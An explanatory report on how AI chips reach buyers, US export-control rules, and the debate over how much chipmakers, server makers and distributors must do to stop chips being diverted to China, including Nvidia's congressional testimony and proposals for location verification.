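# Due diligence by chipmakers, server makers and distributors against the diversion of AI chips

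## How AI chips reach buyers and what export law asks of sellers

AI chips are processors designed for the huge number of simultaneous calculations needed to train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the leading designer is the US company Nvidia. Since 2022, US law has required a licence to send the more powerful AI chips to China and a number of other countries. Many have reached China without a licence, usually through intermediaries. Moving controlled goods to a buyer, place or use that the law forbids is called diversion, and it usually happens after a sale that looked lawful. Sellers try to prevent it through due diligence, which means checking the buyer, its owners, its stated use and the delivery site before and after a sale.

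The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had brought computing power equal to that of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations, few of which have been tested in court, account for nearly 300,000 of these. The rest comes from modelling that depends largely on a guess about what share of smuggling comes to light, which Epoch AI put at anywhere from 10 to 80 percent.

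### The path of one server

Nvidia seldom sells a single chip to the organisation that will use it. A common building block for data centres is the baseboard, a circuit board that links eight GPUs. An eight-GPU server is a complete computer containing one baseboard. Suppose one such server ends up in a data centre in Malaysia run by a cloud company, which rents out computing power over the internet.

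Nvidia designs its chips but relies on other companies to make them. According to Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report for the year to January 2025, the silicon comes from foundries such as TSMC in Taiwan, the memory from SK Hynix, Micron or Samsung, and contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron do the final assembly and testing. Parts and boards cross borders, mostly within Asia. These suppliers work to Nvidia's orders, often before there is an end user (the organisation that finally installs and runs the hardware), and have no particular reason to know who that will be.

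Next, Nvidia sells the board. Its direct customers include server makers such as Supermicro, Dell and Lenovo, which turn boards into complete machines, and distributors, which buy to resell. Three direct customers, which Nvidia does not name, brought in 34 percent of its revenue that year. Cloud companies, ordinary businesses and public bodies are mostly indirect customers, meaning they buy Nvidia's chips from someone else. Nvidia may well know the large ones, since its engineers help cloud companies plan their systems, but it is not a party to the contract of sale.

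The server maker sells a finished machine, so it has an obvious opportunity to ask who will run it. It deals directly with the end user if it sells to the Malaysian cloud company, but if a distributor takes the cloud company's order, the server maker learns only what the distributor chooses to pass on. The exporter also varies from sale to sale. It may be the server maker, the distributor, or a buyer whose freight company collects the servers from the warehouse. It need not be Nvidia, which has already been paid for its chips by then.

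The cloud company installs the server and rents time on it to tenants. It is the hardware's end user, even though tenants decide what the server computes, and it may be the only company in the chain that deals with them. An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China, a business magazine, that the company sells mainly to well-known partners, who work with it to ensure that all sales comply with US export rules. Compliance therefore depends a good deal on how carefully those partners check their buyers.

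### Which chips need a licence, and since when

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on the export of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The US government first restricted Nvidia's AI chips in August 2022, when it announced that the A100 and H100 would need a licence for export to China (including Hong Kong and Macau) and Russia. BIS released the general controls on advanced computing chips on 7 October 2022, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) later widened them.

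BIS defines the controlled chips mainly by their performance, so Nvidia was able to design two slower versions, the A800 and H800, for Chinese customers. In October 2023 BIS tightened the thresholds to cover both, along with several less powerful chips and the RTX 4090, a gaming card. The same changes extended the licence requirement to many more countries, among them Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever that company takes delivery. An address in a friendly country therefore no longer settles whether a sale needs a licence, and the seller also has to know who owns the buyer.

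Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall below the new thresholds. The Commerce Department began requiring a licence for that chip too in April 2025, and lifted the restriction in July.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world, with exceptions, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that May that it would not enforce it. BIS formally repealed the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which has been in force since 19 November 2026. Instead of requiring licences worldwide, BIS extended the licence requirement to five countries where it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent can still receive chips there without a licence, provided the seller meets certain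 reporting requirements.

Until mid-November 2026, a seller could ordinarily ship the server to Malaysia without a licence or any prior official review if the cloud company had no parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Now the seller must apply for a licence unless the buyer is American. A server bound for Germany or Japan still ordinarily needs no licence.

### Exports, reexports and sales at home

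Exports, reexports and transfers within a country can all require a licence. An export is the shipment of a controlled item out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, for example when the Malaysian company sends its server on to Hong Kong. A transfer within a country is a change of end user or end use that involves no border crossing, for example when the Malaysian company sells the server to the firm next door. So the question of whether a licence is needed can come up again long after the first sale, and the person who has to answer it may be someone the original seller has never met.

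Much of this hardware never enters the United States. The EAR still cover it through the foreign direct product rule, which applies to certain goods made abroad with US technology or software. For advanced computing items, the rule applies whatever the destination, and the November 2026 changes did not alter this, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS therefore has jurisdiction over a server shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia, just as it does over one shipped from California.

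By contrast, a server maker can normally sell to a buyer inside the United States without BIS approval, because the sale itself is not an export. The seller may not proceed with "knowledge" that an unlawful export will follow, which under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability that it will. Without such knowledge, the duty to obtain a licence falls on whoever later ships the goods abroad.

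In October 2024 a Houston shell company, Hao Global, bought 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo for $10.8 million, or about $180,000 a board. Its owner, who has since pleaded guilty, told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong, according to The Wire China's account of court documents. Lenovo described the transaction as a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified its identity and paperwork, and nothing in the documents indicates that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Because Lenovo understood that the boards would stay in the United States, only the smugglers knew that they needed an export licence.

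### Where the bill goes and where the chips go

Published sales figures are a poor guide to where the hardware is. In fiscal 2025, customers with a billing address in Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion, or 18 percent, of Nvidia's revenue. Shipments to Singapore came to less than 2 percent of revenue, so hardware worth at least $21 billion was billed there and delivered elsewhere. Nvidia said that customers use Singapore to centralise invoicing, but its accounts do not break those goods down by destination.

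The gap attracted suspicion because the Singapore figure had grown tenfold in two years while total revenue had grown just under fivefold. The gap alone is not evidence of diversion, since multinational companies commonly run their purchasing through one office, and Singapore is a natural place for it. TrendForce's *Singapore States Less Than 1% of NVIDIA's Revenue Tied to Physical Shipments* (2025) reports that Tan See Leng, a Singaporean trade minister, gave a still lower figure for goods physically delivered there, under 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue. The gap does show that a seller or investigator can learn almost nothing from a billing address about where a server will run.

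Nvidia has since changed its method. It sorted revenue by the location of each customer's headquarters in the *Segment Information* note to its fiscal 2026 accounts, and restated earlier years to match. The change raised the fiscal 2025 revenue attributed to China, including Hong Kong, from $17.1 billion to $25.0 billion, although the underlying sales were the same. Some of the difference presumably reflects Chinese companies that pay through offices abroad, and much of what Nvidia sold them needed no licence at the time.

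The 2023 ownership rule depends on who controls a purchase. A customer's headquarters are a better clue to that than invoices, but they do not show where the chips are delivered. The same note shows that Nvidia can estimate where its end customers are, beyond the companies it sells to directly. It estimated that 76 percent of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan, where many contract manufacturers are based, was for end customers in the United States and Europe. That estimate covers billions of dollars of sales and does not show which building a given server is in.

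### Licensed sales and rented computing power

Some of the advanced chips in China arrived legally. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to export such chips to China under a presumption of denial, which in practice meant refusal. It then moved the Nvidia H200 and comparable or weaker chips to case-by-case review, under terms published in the Federal Register (2026). Among other things, the exporter must certify that its shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must check each shipment, though it may test only a sample, and the Chinese recipient must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

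A seller can lawfully ship an H200 to a customer in Shanghai under such a licence, but the chip is diverted if the customer gets it through a shell company in Singapore instead. The shell company could not easily have obtained its own licence, because BIS kept the presumption of denial for reexports. The relaxation does not cover Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips.

Renting is another lawful route, or was until recently. A Chinese company that trains a model on servers in Malaysia never takes possession of any hardware, and BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power this way is not subject to the EAR. The law firm Wiley Rein traces that history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) and concludes that the November 2026 rule narrows the carve-out without entirely ending it. Epoch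 AI left offshore rental out of its smuggling estimate because it was generally permitted.

Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence if it has knowledge that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 eight-GPU servers. Smaller rentals remain lawful, as do the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS also made claims about the legal status of earlier rentals that Morrison Foerster considers contestable,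 so what was lawful before November 2026 may also be disputed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to bring the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for AI.) BIS expects chip exporters, as well as data centres, to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. Sellers also have to ask about the cloud company's tenants, who used to concern only the cloud company, because who the tenant is can now determine whether the sale of the server needs a licence.

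Nvidia's account of AI chip diversion has changed. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled, and spoke of leaks along a "complicated and vast" supply chain. Caro (2026) compares the two statements in an opinion article for Fortune, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, and asks who is responsible for knowing where the chips go. That question has two parts. The first is how much a seller must find out about its buyers and where its hardware is. The second is who is responsible when the seller does not find out: the chip designer, the server maker, the distributor, or only the smuggler who lied to them.

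## The case that sellers need only screen customers and obey the law

The limited-duty position holds that a seller has done its part once it has screened the buyer, followed up any red flags (facts about a buyer or an order that suggest diversion) and obeyed the law. On this view, if the hardware later turns up in Shenzhen, the blame lies with whoever lied to get it. Huang (2026) expressed this idea in his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang*: "the U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully."

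BIS guidance supports this position, since it generally lets an exporter take a customer's word about who will use the goods and where, unless something about the sale looks suspicious. The same guidance warns exporters against "self-blinding", or avoiding bad information, as Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The duty is therefore limited, but a seller can still fail it by screening carelessly or ignoring a red flag. The chairmen of two House committees suspect that Nvidia may have done so, and in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026) they questioned whether the company had "maintained basic export control compliance systems".

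Nvidia, which has an obvious commercial interest in this position, has been its most prominent public defender. Server makers and distributors could make most of the same arguments equally well, and Lenovo made one of them when it said a customer had deceived it.

### Laptops, pickup trucks and AI servers

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, compared AI chips to ordinary goods in a sworn interview with the two House committees on 2 December 2026. Lawmakers pressed him on why Nvidia could not say where its chips were after a sale. "These aren't products that have an inherent tracking mechanism in them," he answered, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026). He said that nobody knows where all of Dell's laptops or Toyota's vehicles are, and that some of the vehicles ended up with the militant group ISIS.

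Manufacturers do not normally track goods after selling them. The goods belong to the buyer, who can move or resell them without asking. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang repeatedly told senators that Nvidia follows the export rules but cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain.

Teter's comparison is fair for some of Nvidia's products, since nobody could reasonably expect the company to know where each RTX 4090 gaming card is. The comparison works much less well for data-centre hardware.

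The most obvious difference is price. Nvidia's flagship systems hold up to 72 GPUs and cost millions of dollars, according to *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (Droulers, 2025). Even an eight-GPU server with recent chips lists for roughly half a million dollars in the United States. If inspecting a delivery site costs $10,000, that is about 2 percent of the price of one such server, and few data centres buy only one. The same visit would add perhaps a quarter to the price of a pickup truck and cost several times as much as a laptop.

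Nvidia also has far fewer buyers than Toyota. Toyota sells millions of vehicles a year, many of them to private drivers, whereas three direct customers brought in about a third of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2025. Teter testified that Nvidia also typically knows who buys its chips from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, "Not 100 per cent, but oftentimes" (AsiaOne, *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales*, 2026). It may not know who those buyers sell to, and he said that visibility becomes much more difficult with cloud companies' customers. Nvidia therefore knows much more about where its hardware goes than Toyota knows about its trucks, but not enough to follow every server to its final user.

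A truck can run wherever there is fuel, but a large AI system needs a data centre with a heavy power supply and cooling, which limits where it can be and makes it easier to inspect. In May 2025 Huang himself cited the bulk of these machines as an argument against smuggling, saying that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, "so you're not going to be putting that in your pocket". That argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that the hardware is as hard to keep track of as a laptop. Smaller units do travel easily, however, such as the baseboards that Hao Global bought from Lenovo, which went to Hong Kong by air. An inspector who finds a server in its rack can also confirm only that it was there that day.

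The legal difference between pickups and chips matters most for the argument that a seller's responsibility ends when ownership passes. The owner of a used pickup can resell it in most of the world without considering US export rules, but the EAR still cover an advanced AI chip after every resale. However, they put the duty to obtain a licence on whoever reexports the chip. Unless Nvidia has "knowledge" that a chip will be reexported without a required licence, the law is therefore closer to Teter's view than his weak comparison might suggest.

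Teter's remark about tracking describes the chips as Nvidia has built them, which is partly a matter of choice. The company is now rolling out location software, with more than 100,000 GPUs enrolled, though Teter said it does not suit the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, had already argued in March 2026 that AI chips should have at least as good a chain of custody as a pair of sneakers, noting that "Amazon can tell you where a package is at any given moment" (Tom's Hardware, *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China*). That seems right for the journey to the buyer, but Amazon stops tracking a parcel once it is delivered, and diversion often begins after delivery.

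### Sellers as victims

Smugglers often get hardware by deceiving sellers with shell companies, forged papers and invented end users. A seller that has asked sensible questions and received false answers looks more like a victim than an accomplice. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips had entered China illegally, but it found no evidence that Nvidia was involved or knew, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*.

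The best-known prosecution also lends the argument some support. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026) reports allegations that serial numbers were swapped using heat guns and dummy servers were set out to fool auditors. If the allegations are true, an honest inspector could have counted the machines on site and left satisfied. Prosecutors have said they are investigating employees, not Supermicro or Nvidia as companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*.

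But one of the three people charged is a Supermicro co-founder, who has pleaded not guilty, and another was a sales manager. It is harder for a company to claim that outsiders deceived it if its own senior people helped arrange the deception. Taiwanese authorities also detained an Nvidia employee in July 2026 on suspicion of falsifying business documents. Neither company faces charges in these cases, but that does not establish that their checks were adequate.

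The argument also has a problem when chips pass through a chain of sellers. After the charges, Huang urged Supermicro to improve its compliance and told reporters, "We insist our partners are compliant" (Tom's Hardware, *After $2.5 billion Supermicro smuggling bust, Nvidia CEO urges company to fix*). Nvidia can reasonably expect this of a server maker, which is closer to the buyer. But the server maker may in turn rely on a distributor, and the distributor on its customer's signature. If each company is allowed to rely on the next one's word, one dishonest party is enough to defeat the whole chain's checks.

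### What a company cannot find out

Companies also lack police powers. Nvidia can ask to see a data centre, but it cannot get a search warrant, seize a buyer's bank records or question the buyer's staff under oath. Huang told senators that Nvidia had come to suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, did not want it "to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia could not force Megaspeed to open them, but it could stop selling to the company, and it did. Megaspeed is under investigation for possible diversion and has denied wrongdoing.

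Companies also lack the intelligence that governments collect. Huang testified that he had never received a government briefing about a Megaspeed executive whom some US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence, an allegation that China denies. In his written statement, he concluded that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

This is probably the most persuasive of the arguments, but it supports cooperation with the government more than it supports a limited duty. A seller sees orders, deliveries and refused inspections that officials may never hear about. Nvidia can hardly be blamed for lacking the government's information, but Teter said the company did not tell the US government when it put Megaspeed on its no-sell list, which names customers Nvidia refuses to supply.

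### Whether smuggled chips are worth having

Nvidia has argued repeatedly that smuggling does not pay, because it will not repair or support diverted hardware. If so, the market itself deters some smuggling, and sellers have less need for elaborate checks. Responding to the Financial Times report, the company called data centres built from smuggled products "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", as quoted in Newsio's *Nvidia addresses AI chip smuggling, says bootleg datacenters are a losing proposition* (2025). Huang told shareholders in June 2026 that advanced data centres need "trusted hardware, software, networking, and continuing support", so anyone who assembles one from smuggled parts will reach a dead end. A month later, a spokesperson called smuggling "a nonstarter".

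Losing support must make smuggled servers harder to run. A data centre with thousands of GPUs will have regular failures, and an operator that cannot call Nvidia has to find spare parts and repairs elsewhere. But the price of smuggled servers suggests that many buyers are willing to accept this. The Next Web put the grey-market price of a server with Nvidia's B300 chips at about $1 million in China, nearly double the US list price, and attributed the increase to the crackdown on smuggling. The premium therefore reflects scarcity and is some evidence that enforcement works. It is also strong evidence that the servers are useful, since few people would pay double for a machine they could not run. Epoch AI's estimate of the scale of smuggling also suggests that buyers find them useful. Withholding support makes smuggled chips less attractive, but it has plainly not stopped the trade.

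### Whether strict checks drive buyers away

Vetting also burdens honest customers. A cloud company in Malaysia might prefer a supplier that does not ask for its owners' names, its floor plan or a list of its tenants. If that supplier is Huawei, a Chinese company that makes its own AI chips, the United States loses the sale and any view of what the data centre is doing.

Huang has long made a broader version of this argument. In May 2025 he called limiting American technology around the world "precisely wrong". A year later he said Huawei was "flourishing in our absence" and exporting its technology to the rest of the world, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. Teter spoke more directly about vetting when a congressman asked him about the licence terms for H200 sales to China. Nvidia had reportedly proposed applying some customer-screening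 requirements only to purchases of $1 billion or more. Teter answered that more detailed checks on smaller users could lead cloud companies to reject the terms, according to the summary in Evans (2026), *What Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales*.

The evidence that strict checks drive buyers to Huawei is thin. Huang was talking about restrictions on sales, a much greater obstacle than a questionnaire or a site visit. Teter was making a prediction about Chinese cloud companies. Neither man's remarks show that a buyer in Malaysia or Germany has turned to Huawei because a seller asked too many questions. The grey-market price also weakens this argument. Chinese companies presumably have easier access to Huawei's chips than anyone else, yet some of them will pay double for Nvidia's. Sellers with strict checks may well lose some sales, particularly of less advanced chips,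 but it is difficult to say how many.

### What Nvidia conceded in December 2026

Nvidia used to defend itself mainly by denying there was a problem. In spring 2025 the AI company Anthropic described smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps and packing them alongside live lobsters, and Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales". On 17 May Huang said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He added that customers knew the rules and wanted to keep buying, "so they monitor themselves very carefully".

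Banks and Warren argue that reporting available at the time contradicted Huang's statement. They cite a Singaporean investigation, a rise of more than 3,000 percent in Malaysia's GPU imports in a year, and Chinese engineers who arrived in Malaysia with hard drives. The investigation is the strongest evidence of the three. It does not prove diversion, but it is a reason not to say that there is no evidence of it. The other two are weaker, because a country building data centres would be expected to import more GPUs, and the engineers may only have been renting computing power in Malaysia, which was generally lawful.

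Nvidia repeated its "no evidence" line to the Financial Times in July 2025. That December, a report alleged that smugglers had built data centres to deceive Nvidia and its server makers, then dismantled them and moved the equipment to China. Gizmodo's *Nvidia* quotes the company's reply that it had seen no substantiation and that such smuggling "seems far-fetched", though it pursued every tip. After the Supermicro charges in March 2026, Nvidia focused less on denying that smuggling happened and more on arguing that it was unprofitable, calling diversion "a losing proposition across the board" and enforcement "rigorous and effective".

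On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", which NPR described as his first public acknowledgement of this. In his written statement, he said he believed that Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them to China or would do so. When Warren accused him of misleading the public, he replied that his earlier statement "was not a lie", because he believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips.

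The concession refutes the claim that the hardware is too big to smuggle, and it badly weakens the claim that customers can be left to monitor themselves. It does not refute the limited-duty position's central claim that a seller has done nothing wrong if it checked its buyer and did not know about the diversion. That claim never depended on smuggling being rare, because it treats the seller as a victim of smugglers.

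Even if Huang's statement is entirely true, it does not settle whether Nvidia met its legal duty. It concerns Nvidia's own customers, but much of the hardware passes through server makers and distributors to companies that may not be Nvidia's customers. It also depends on what Nvidia believed, and under the EAR the authorities can infer knowledge from a company's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts. Nvidia could sincerely have believed that a customer was honest while disregarding facts that made diversion highly probable.

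## The case that sellers must find out where their chips go

The duty-to-know position holds that sellers of advanced AI chips must find out where the chips are and keep checking after the sale. Under this position, an order for hundreds of AI servers is reason enough to investigate, however good the buyer's paperwork looks. The limited-duty position, by contrast, allows a seller to take the buyer's word until something looks wrong.

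People who hold this view disagree about how far the duty goes. Before shipping the hardware, a seller would at least have to find out who owns the buyer and where the hardware is going. Under a more demanding version, the seller would also have to monitor the hardware after shipping it. Under the most demanding version, the seller would be responsible for diversion even if it did nothing wrong.

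### What sellers control and what they can see

Nvidia had an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the AI chip market in mid-2025, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. All the evidence of AI chip smuggling up to then involved Nvidia's chips. CNAS therefore argues that if Nvidia tightened its checks and made its distributors do the same, the tighter checks would cover most smuggling cases. Nvidia could also refuse to supply partners that did not cooperate.

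Nvidia has already used this kind of leverage. In November 2026 it reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). A supplier that can set such a condition can presumably also require its customers to disclose where their servers are.

Nvidia can also see patterns that no single server maker can. Suppose a smuggling ring orders ten servers each from Supermicro, Dell and Lenovo. Each company sees a modest order, but Nvidia might see all thirty servers, because it often knows who its server makers' customers are. CNAS notes that large orders often involve a three-way negotiation between the buyer, the server maker and Nvidia, so Nvidia may deal with a buyer even when it is not a party to the sale.

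This view of the market is of little use if Nvidia doesn't share it. Teter testified that Nvidia had blocked sales to Megaspeed and to companies associated with one of its former executives. But he indicated that Nvidia may not have told the server makers that supply customers in Southeast Asia, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). If it did not, a customer that Nvidia refused to supply could have kept ordering the same chips from a server maker.

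Outsiders can also detect diversion, which makes it harder for sellers to argue that nobody could. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 of these chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of much larger contracts and through companies without credentials. Sellers see an order before anything ships, whereas a purchase record in China may surface only after the chips have arrived.

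### What sellers gain by not asking

A seller earns as much from a diverted chip as from any other. Warren told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Huang had for years endangered national security to raise Nvidia's profits (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

It is unclear how much Nvidia gains from smuggling. CNAS estimated that smugglers probably took more than 100,000 banned chips into China in 2024, worth several billion dollars. Nvidia's revenue was about $130 billion in the fiscal year that roughly matches 2024, so even if all the smuggling money had gone to Nvidia, it would have been a few percent of the total. CNAS also thought that US demand was strong enough for Nvidia to redirect sales from risky buyers in Asia to more trustworthy ones at home. If so, Nvidia would have sold many of the smuggled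 chips anyway, and its profit motive is weaker than Warren suggests. But careful checks would then also cost a seller little, because it could sell the chips to someone else if it turned away a doubtful buyer.

The temptation is probably greater for server makers and distributors, which compete with one another to sell the same chips. CNAS cites a smuggler who told The Information, a technology news site, that he got thousands of chips from companies such as Dell and Supermicro through "strong personal relationships" with their sales representatives. This account rests only on the smuggler's word, but a salesperson could plausibly prefer not to question a regular customer.

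CNAS blames the law more than greed for sellers' ignorance of where their chips go. It argues that the regulations give companies an incentive "to know as little as possible" about who ends up with their chips, provided they do the limited checking needed to avoid legal trouble. Criminal penalties, for example, require a wilful violation. BIS guidance warns sellers against avoiding bad information, but it does much less to make them look for it. Supporters of a duty to know therefore want sellers to be required to ask, because they expect sellers to stop asking if they are allowed to.

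### What Warren, Banks and Mast have demanded

Banks, a Republican, and Warren, a Democrat, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 23 March 2026, days after the Supermicro charges. Nvidia's due diligence responsibilities, they argued in the letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, "cannot be waived or outsourced". They asked the department to do three things:

- Pause and review all active licences for advanced Nvidia chips and servers going to China or to intermediaries in Southeast Asia, until BIS has verified the end users in person and ensured that Nvidia has strengthened its compliance program.
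- Require future licence applications for those intermediaries to include binding end-user commitments that independent auditors can check, with automatic revocation of the licence after a verified breach.
- Determine whether Nvidia's statements about diversion were materially false or misleading, and whether they influenced licensing decisions.

The senators are right that Nvidia cannot escape its own legal duties by blaming a partner. But the duty to obtain a licence falls on the exporter, which may not be Nvidia. Banks and Warren also asked a lot of BIS in their letter. They wanted government inspections because they no longer trusted assurances from executives with a financial stake, which is partly an argument for having someone other than the seller check where the chips go.

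Warren next wrote to Nvidia, addressing a letter on 1 June 2026 to Teter and to Brooke Seawell, who chairs the board's audit committee (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She asked whether the audit committee agreed that the diversion of billions of dollars' worth of products was a material legal or regulatory risk, and whether it had evaluated customer checks and post-sale monitoring since the Supermicro indictment. She also asked whether anyone independent had examined the compliance program, and what records the audit committee had received to support executives' claims of "no evidence" of diversion. Nvidia could not easily answer the last question with a general assurance, because the audit committee either received such records or did not.

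The June letter is more cautious about the law than the March letter. Warren wrote that Nvidia "may need to investigate" abnormal circumstances, which is close to what defenders of a limited duty already accept. Her questions to the board go beyond what she says the law requires.

The harshest criticism came from Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. On 1 December 2026, after a closed interview with Huang that lasted most of the day, he accused Huang of "a willful blindness to the crossroads of national security and his chips", according to Gulf News' *Nvidia chief accused of 'willful blindness' after US Congress grilling* (2026). Three days later, Mast and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, repeated the charge in writing. They counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" in the transcript, according to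 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

Wilful blindness is also a legal concept, but Mast was making a political criticism. Mast's evidence is mixed. Huang could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what due diligence it had done on the company or why it had stopped selling to it, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Huang testified that Teter was responsible for customer due diligence. A chief executive can reasonably delegate that work, and forgetting its findings is different from avoiding them. Still, Huang had 27 days to prepare and must have expected questions about Megaspeed.

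Mast blames Nvidia, but he also accused a Trump administration official of helping the company "evade" export rules and called that official "the one guilty in all of this", according to *GOP Rep Accuses Trump Administration Official of Helping Nvidia ‘Evade’ U.S. Export* (Boniello, 2026).

### Checking buyers before the sale

Almost everyone, including Nvidia, accepts some checking before a sale. They disagree about whether a seller must look beyond the paperwork when nothing seems wrong, and whether the law should require it to.

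*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommends that exporters use specialised software to search corporate filings and other public records for hidden links between a buyer and restricted organisations. CNAS wants stronger checks on every substantial purchase of controlled chips. The checks would be voluntary, but companies would share their plans with BIS, which would periodically verify that they had carried them out. The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, wants a legal requirement and supports the Chip Security Act, a bill that it says would require makers of controlled chips to be able to confirm that each shipment reaches its intended buyer.

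Customer checks are already mandatory for some sales. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* explains that know-your-customer procedures are among the conditions for licensed H200 exports to China. Sales that need no licence don't have this condition.

The main objection is that smugglers design their front companies to pass these checks. CNAS cites a case reported by The Information in which a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100 chips for $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a shell company there, with a website and an email address, and rented space in a data centre to fool any Nvidia inspectors. Some weeks later the chips went to China. Setting up a shell company can take hours and cost a few thousand dollars, whereas exposing one can take years.

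But a seller can decline an order without proving that the buyer is a smuggler. A new company with a new website, no trading history and $120 million to spend ought to fail any serious check, even if nobody learns who is behind it. Some honest start-ups would fail too, which is a real drawback. This argument is weaker for the other kind of front that CNAS describes, a genuine cloud company that buys large volumes directly from server makers or chipmakers and sends only part of what it buys to China. Such a company has real customers and a real data centre, so a check before the sale may find nothing wrong.

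### Monitoring chips after the sale

That is the main reason to keep checking after delivery. Banks and Warren wrote that export controls work only if companies "meaningfully, aggressively monitor their supply chains". CNAS and the supporters of the Chip Security Act also want monitoring, and Nvidia has taken steps towards it. Prokerala's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's interview, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States to use its location software. BIS will be able to audit the results.

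Suppliers have traditionally checked where their chips go by visiting the customer's data centre. A visiting supplier would probably notice if the AI servers were missing, and the customer would find it hard to explain why. The rented space in Malaysia shows why one visit is not enough. If the supplier may return at any time, the smuggler has to keep the chips in Malaysia, where they are no use to the buyer in China, or fill the racks with convincing dummies.

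CNAS considers manual inspections too easy to fool and prefers to verify location through the chip itself. A trusted computer in a known place sends a query to the chip and times the reply. If a computer in Singapore receives the reply within ten milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. That rules out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A slow reply does not prove that the chip has moved, since network delays can also cause one.

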